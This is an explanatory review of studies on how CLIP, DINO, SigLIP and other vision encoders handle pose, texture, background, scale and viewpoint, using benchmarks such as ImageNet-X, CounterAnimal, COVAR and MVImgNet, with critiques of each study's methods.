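When PE-core was being developed, its accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 2.4 points after heavier cropping, mirror flips and changes of brightness and saturation were added to the training images. The average rise over six test sets was 0.7 points. The cropping may have helped with badly framed objects, or the brightness changes with dim rooms. Scores for each of ObjectNet's room, rotation and viewpoint labels could help to narrow this down, but *Perception Encoder* gives only overall accuracies.

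OOD-CV would allow a more direct test, but none of the studies of foundation models described below used it. Other researchers may have published foundation models' scores on its five factors.

### CLIP on the ImageNet-X factors

The largest comparison by factor uses ImageNet-X. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) tests 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 CLIP models further trained on ImageNet, and 127 other ImageNet classifiers on the ten factors whose photograph counts were most usable.

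For each factor, they plotted every model's accuracy on photographs with that factor against its overall accuracy, and fitted a line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy with the factor) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(overall accuracy)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. A model above the line scores higher on the factor than its overall accuracy predicts. For example, if the line predicts 60% on texture photographs for a model with 76% overall accuracy, and the model gets 66%, its advantage is 6 points. Tu and colleagues call this advantage effective robustness.

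Compared with other models of the same overall accuracy, zero-shot CLIP did better on subcategory, colour, shape, texture, and both smaller and larger objects. It did worse on pose and partial view, and about the same on background. The paper's discussion gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

The weakness on pose is partly the other side of CLIP's strengths. If two models have the same overall accuracy and one does better on some photographs, it must do worse on others. The six factors that favour CLIP are the top factor for 9,282 photographs, while pose and partial view are the top factor for 15,671. If CLIP is level on everything else, an average advantage of 1 point on the six factors requires an average disadvantage of about 0.6 points on pose and partial view. (This assumes that Tu and colleagues sorted the photographs by top factor. If they used every tick, the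 groups overlap and the trade-off is less exact.)

CLIP does worse on pose than its overall accuracy predicts, but a CLIP model with higher overall accuracy than an ImageNet classifier could still classify more of the pose photographs correctly.

The source of the training data also affected which factors a model handled well. Tu and colleagues compared CLIP models trained on LAION, a public web collection, with models trained on WIT, OpenAI's private one. At the same overall accuracy, the LAION models did better on shape and the WIT models did better on background and pose. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed the same trend, so more images from the same source raised accuracy without changing the pattern of weaknesses.

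The best argument for using factor scores to choose a foundation model is that CLIP models with different training data can have the same average score but somewhat different weaknesses. Among the 209 ImageNet classifiers that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested, by contrast, overall accuracy predicted performance on each factor well.

An extended version of the study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), added 25 zero-shot models, many with lower accuracy, and found the same advantages and disadvantages. Both versions predate SigLIP 2, PE-core and DINOv3, so the weakness on pose they found in models from 2021 to 2024 may or may not apply to newer models.

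### Why a lower error ratio can mislead

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, also used ImageNet-X, but compared error ratios. They tested a transformer and a convolutional network trained with ImageNet's labels, and a CLIP model of each architecture trained on LAION-400M. The CLIP models had lower ratios, particularly for shape, subcategory, texture, object blocking and darker lighting. The researchers describe this as a significant advantage for CLIP, but note that the ratios are relative to overall accuracy.

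An error ratio is relative to a model's own overall error rate, so a model with a lower ratio does not necessarily make fewer errors. The supervised transformer's overall accuracy was 85.5% and the CLIP transformer's was 67.0%, which gives error rates of 14.5% and 33.0%. If the supervised model had an error ratio of 2 for texture, it would misclassify 29% of the texture photographs. CLIP would need a ratio below 0.88 to misclassify fewer.

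But texture had the highest ratio in all four models. The ratios average about 1, so the highest can't be much below 1, and CLIP must have misclassified roughly a third or more of the texture photographs. CLIP's lower ratio doesn't mean it made fewer mistakes on them.

One might also expect lower ratios from a less accurate model, as with the smaller EfficientNets. Tu and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing models with the same overall accuracy, and CLIP still does better on shape, subcategory and texture. But the two studies used the same photographs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across separate test sets would be.

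### Texture and further training

Researchers also test reliance on texture with edited images that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among decisions that follow either the outline or the texture, shape bias is the share that follow the outline. Vishniakov and colleagues found a shape bias of 46.4% for the CLIP transformer. The two CLIP models had shape biases 7 and 12 points higher than their supervised counterparts, but more than half of their decisions still followed texture.

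Training CLIP further on ImageNet's labels removes some of this advantage. In the extended study by Tu and colleagues, it lowered one CLIP transformer's shape bias from 57.5% to 40.1% and another's from 47.3% to 34.5%. Training on the same photographs with CLIP's own method, which matches images to text, left their shape bias at 56.1% and 44.8%, so the photographs themselves don't explain most of the loss.

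Models relied even more on texture when this further training used higher-resolution images. For one of the largest models, raising the resolution from 224 to 336 pixels increased ImageNet accuracy from 88% to 89% but lowered shape bias from 51% to 42%. Accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of images repainted in the textures of artworks, fell from 32% to 28%. All seven pairs of models that Tu and colleagues tested showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at ImageNet accuracy would choose the version that depends more on texture.

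Those images are artificial, but the ImageNet-X results were similar. Relative to their overall accuracy, CLIP models with further ImageNet training did worse on texture than zero-shot CLIP. The weakness varies between models, however. Vishniakov and colleagues cite a shape bias of 87% for a 2023 vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as large as the models they tested.

### Unusual backgrounds

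CounterAnimal is a set of photographs of 45 kinds of animal, intended to measure how much CLIP relies on backgrounds. Each kind appears in an easy set and a hard set with different backgrounds. The original CLIP with a base-size transformer misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, a gap of 14.5 points.

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) objects that CounterAnimal divides its photographs into easy and hard sets by CLIP's own accuracy. CLIP is therefore bound to score lower on the hard set. Another model would probably show a smaller gap even if it relied on backgrounds just as much, because the photographs were not sorted by its errors.

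The two sets also differ in more than background. Flamingos, for example, tend to have different poses in the easy and hard photographs. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tried to find out which part of each photograph led to CLIP's answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Group the small patches into which CLIP divides a photograph, so that patches with similar features, such as those showing water, belong together.
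2. Hide one group at a time from the network and measure how much the match between the photograph and CLIP's answer weakens.
3. Use the results to make a map of the regions that mattered most.
4. Compare the map with separate outlines of the animal and the background.

By this measure, backgrounds caused 6.2% of the errors in the easy set and 7.3% in the hard set. These errors occurred on about 2.0% of all the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, so backgrounds account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Confusions between similar animals made up 60.4% of errors.

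This probably understates the effect of backgrounds. The map shows what supports the chosen answer, but CLIP's choice depends on the difference between two scores. Suppose a jaguar's body matches "jaguar" and "cheetah" almost equally well, and open grass slightly raises only the "cheetah" score. Nearly all of the support for "cheetah" comes from the animal, so the method would attribute the error to the animal, even though the grass caused it.

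A better test would change the background and keep the same animal, which Agarwal and colleagues approximated with edited images. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, including birds, reptiles, airships and locomotives, and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 backgrounds. The base-size CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

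Their own method attributed only 15.6% of the errors on these images to the background. The error rate was 47.8%, so this share is about 7 percentage points, far less than the 23.8-point fall. Either the method misses many errors that backgrounds cause, or the editing also damaged the objects. Real photographs of the same animal in two places could settle this, but they are hard to get.

CLIP seems to have a problem with unfamiliar backgrounds, though not clearly a worse one than other models of similar accuracy have. It followed the same trend as the ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-X's background factor. Agarwal and colleagues report similar drops for other versions of CLIP.

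### Scale and viewpoint in edited images

Agarwal and colleagues then altered each of the 33,000 images in eleven more ways, including four sizes, two viewpoints, a rotation, a crop and a vertical flip, which turns the picture upside down. The full set, COVAR, has 396,000 images. They tested 18 CLIP-type models on it, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible labels. The table gives accuracies for one of the original CLIP models, a SigLIP 2 model from 2025 and the model with the highest average, which was trained on a filtered web collection called DFN-5B.

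| Change | Original CLIP, base | SigLIP 2, base, 512 pixels | DFN-5B, huge, 378 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 47.9% | 64.9% | 65.2% |
| Also rotated | 30.1% | 60.6% | 61.7% |
| Also flipped vertically | 26.8% | 49.3% | 55.0% |
| Also a new scale | 22.1% | 36.4% | 39.3% |
| Also a new viewpoint | 21.8% | 30.5% | 36.7% |
| Average of all eight subsets | 36.4% | 54.2% | 56.8% |

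Progress has been uneven across factors. The DFN-5B model scores 20 points higher than the original CLIP on average, but it gains 32 points on rotated images and only 15 on images with a new viewpoint. Compared with a new background alone, rotation lowers DFN-5B's score by 3.5 points and the original CLIP's by 17.8. A new viewpoint lowers both models' scores by more than 25 points.

The breakdown is less useful for choosing between similar models. Three of the stronger models have averages between 54.2% and 54.5%. Their accuracies differ by 1.7 points on new backgrounds, 1.8 on scale and 5.4 on viewpoint. A developer who cared mainly about viewpoint might prefer the model that scores best on it, but the average is a fair guide to the other factors.

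Agarwal and colleagues call scale the most challenging change, but 12 of the 18 models in their table were less accurate when the viewpoint changed than when the scale did. Scale stands out more clearly in the share of errors that their method attributes to backgrounds. For a large CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B, another filtered web collection, that share rose from 15.7% to 30.2% when the scale changed, but only to 17.1% when the viewpoint changed. This may be because smaller objects leave more of the picture to the surroundings.

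These results don't contradict CLIP's good performance on small objects in ImageNet-X. Tu and colleagues compared CLIP with other models on that factor, whereas COVAR compares factors within each model. A factor can be hard for CLIP and even harder for other models.

The viewpoint result needs the most caution. A single photograph doesn't show the far side of an object, so an image editor that changes the viewpoint substantially has to make up part of the object. If it does this badly, people would struggle with the image too. Testing people on the same images would help separate the models' weaknesses from the editor's.

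### Viewpoint in real photographs

Real photographs taken from several sides avoid that problem. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) looks for viewpoints at which a small camera movement greatly changes a model's features, the list of numbers it computes from an image. It uses CO3D, a set of videos filmed by people walking around everyday objects, and rendered views of household products.

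For each view v, they calculated an instability score, which is the average distance between the features at v and those at its N nearest views u:

instability(v) = (1/N) × Σ distance(f(v), f(u))

Here f(v) stands for the model's features at view v. Views above the 97th percentile counted as unstable. The researchers automatically divided these into two groups. Accidental views hide an object's structure, as when a painting is seen edge-on. The researchers called the other group OOD (out-of-distribution), and in CO3D it included blurred frames as well as upside-down objects.

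Zero-shot CLIP classified 78.6% of the stable CO3D views correctly, compared with 68.5% of the OOD views and 48.4% of the accidental ones. People would presumably misclassify some of the accidental views too. Most of the other models can't do zero-shot classification, so Michalkiewicz and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each model's features, including CLIP's.

| Model | Stable views | OOD views | Accidental views |
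|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.8% | 95.2% | 77.5% |
| DINOv2 | 98.9% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| SigLIP | 99.9% | 99.1% | 81.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.7% | 96.5% | 87.3% |

DINOv2 matches CLIP on stable views and falls 11 points behind on OOD views, but its OOD set may contain harder photographs. Each model's unstable views were identified from its own features, so the two models were tested on different sets of photographs. The average overlap between two models' sets of OOD views (intersection over union) was only 0.12, which means that two sets of equal size would share about 21% of their views. A fair comparison would test both models on every view that is unstable for either one.

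In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) gave every model the same photographs from MVImgNet, a collection of real objects filmed from many angles. They chose 15 classes, including sofas, toilets and toy cows. The task was segmentation. They stored features from labelled photographs, then labelled each patch of a new photograph based on the 30 most similar stored patches.

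In the easy setting, the stored photographs showed objects from 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and the test photographs came from the angles in between. In the extreme setting, the stored photographs came only from 0 degrees and the test photographs from 15 to 90 degrees. The scores are mIoU, in percent.

| Encoder, base size | Easy | Extreme | Share of easy score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 80.9 | 77.3 | 96% |
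| DINO | 78.2 | 68.6 | 88% |
| DINOv2 | 76.3 | 72.8 | 95% |
| CLIP | 75.5 | 70.1 | 93% |
| TIPS | 66.7 | 46.2 | 69% |
| C-RADIOv2 | 65.3 | 50.6 | 77% |
| SigLIP 2 | 56.4 | 48.1 | 85% |

Here, scores in the easy setting don't fully predict scores in the harder ones. The original DINO leads DINOv2 by 1.9 points in the easy setting but trails it by 4.2 in the extreme one. TIPS and C-RADIOv2 also switch order. Every encoder is tested on the same photographs, so easier photographs can't explain the reversals. Some of the drop in scores may come from having fewer example views rather than from the larger angles, but that also applies to every encoder.

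DINOv3, the newest DINO model, has the highest score in both settings and loses the least, so it shows little of the weakness. SigLIP 2, however, scores below the original CLIP in both settings, even though it is newer and a much stronger zero-shot classifier.

That contrast is a reason not to carry these results over to classification. An encoder needs patch-level features that distinguish a toy cow's edge from the table to outline the cow, but it can name the cow from a single summary of the whole picture. Tu and colleagues also found that DINOv2 was the best of the models they tested at matching points between two views of a scene, which depends on local features too. Neither result shows that DINO-type encoders would score highest on ObjectNet's oddly rotated objects.

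### Recognizing an object and judging its pose

Vision-language models can also answer questions about pose itself. For example, 3DSRBench tests them on the 3D arrangement of objects in images. Pose is not a nuisance factor in these questions, because changing it changes the correct answer. A model could name a chair from any angle and still misidentify which way it faces.

Recognizing an object from any angle can conflict with estimating its pose. If an encoder produced exactly the same features for a chair from every angle, pose would never affect how the chair was classified, but no later stage could use those features to work out how far the chair had turned.

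Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, tested how well models judge rotation. They wrote 2,109 questions about turns around the vertical axis, using images of 73 products photographed on a turntable at 5-degree intervals. In October 2026 they reported results for 12 vision-language models, the newest being GPT-5.4.

| Task | Average of 12 models | GPT-5.4 | People | Chance |
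|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 87.8% | 97.9% | 100.0% | – |
| Was the turn small, medium or large? | 40.5% | 53.1% | 88.9% | 33.3% |
| Was it less than, equal to or more than 90 degrees? | 37.9% | 40.3% | 93.3% | 33.3% |

Most of the models could detect a rotation, but their estimates of its size were little better than chance. When Wang and colleagues asked for an exact angle, three open models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 91.8% of the time. They gave much the same answers without the images, so the preference for those angles came largely from the language part of the models.

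None of these questions required a model to name the product, so the low scores are not evidence that unusual poses make objects hard to recognize. GPT-5.4's higher score on the second task suggests that newer models may be improving, but it was almost 36 points below the human score. On the 90-degree task, GPT-5.4 did no better than the much older and smaller GPT-4o-mini, which scored 42.0%.

The internal features of three open models contained some information about rotation that the models didn't use in their answers. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these features, and it judged the size of a turn better than the models' own answers did. They then trained a small decoder to read rotation from the features and give it to the model as text. This raised the average score across the benchmark's eight tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points without changing the models.
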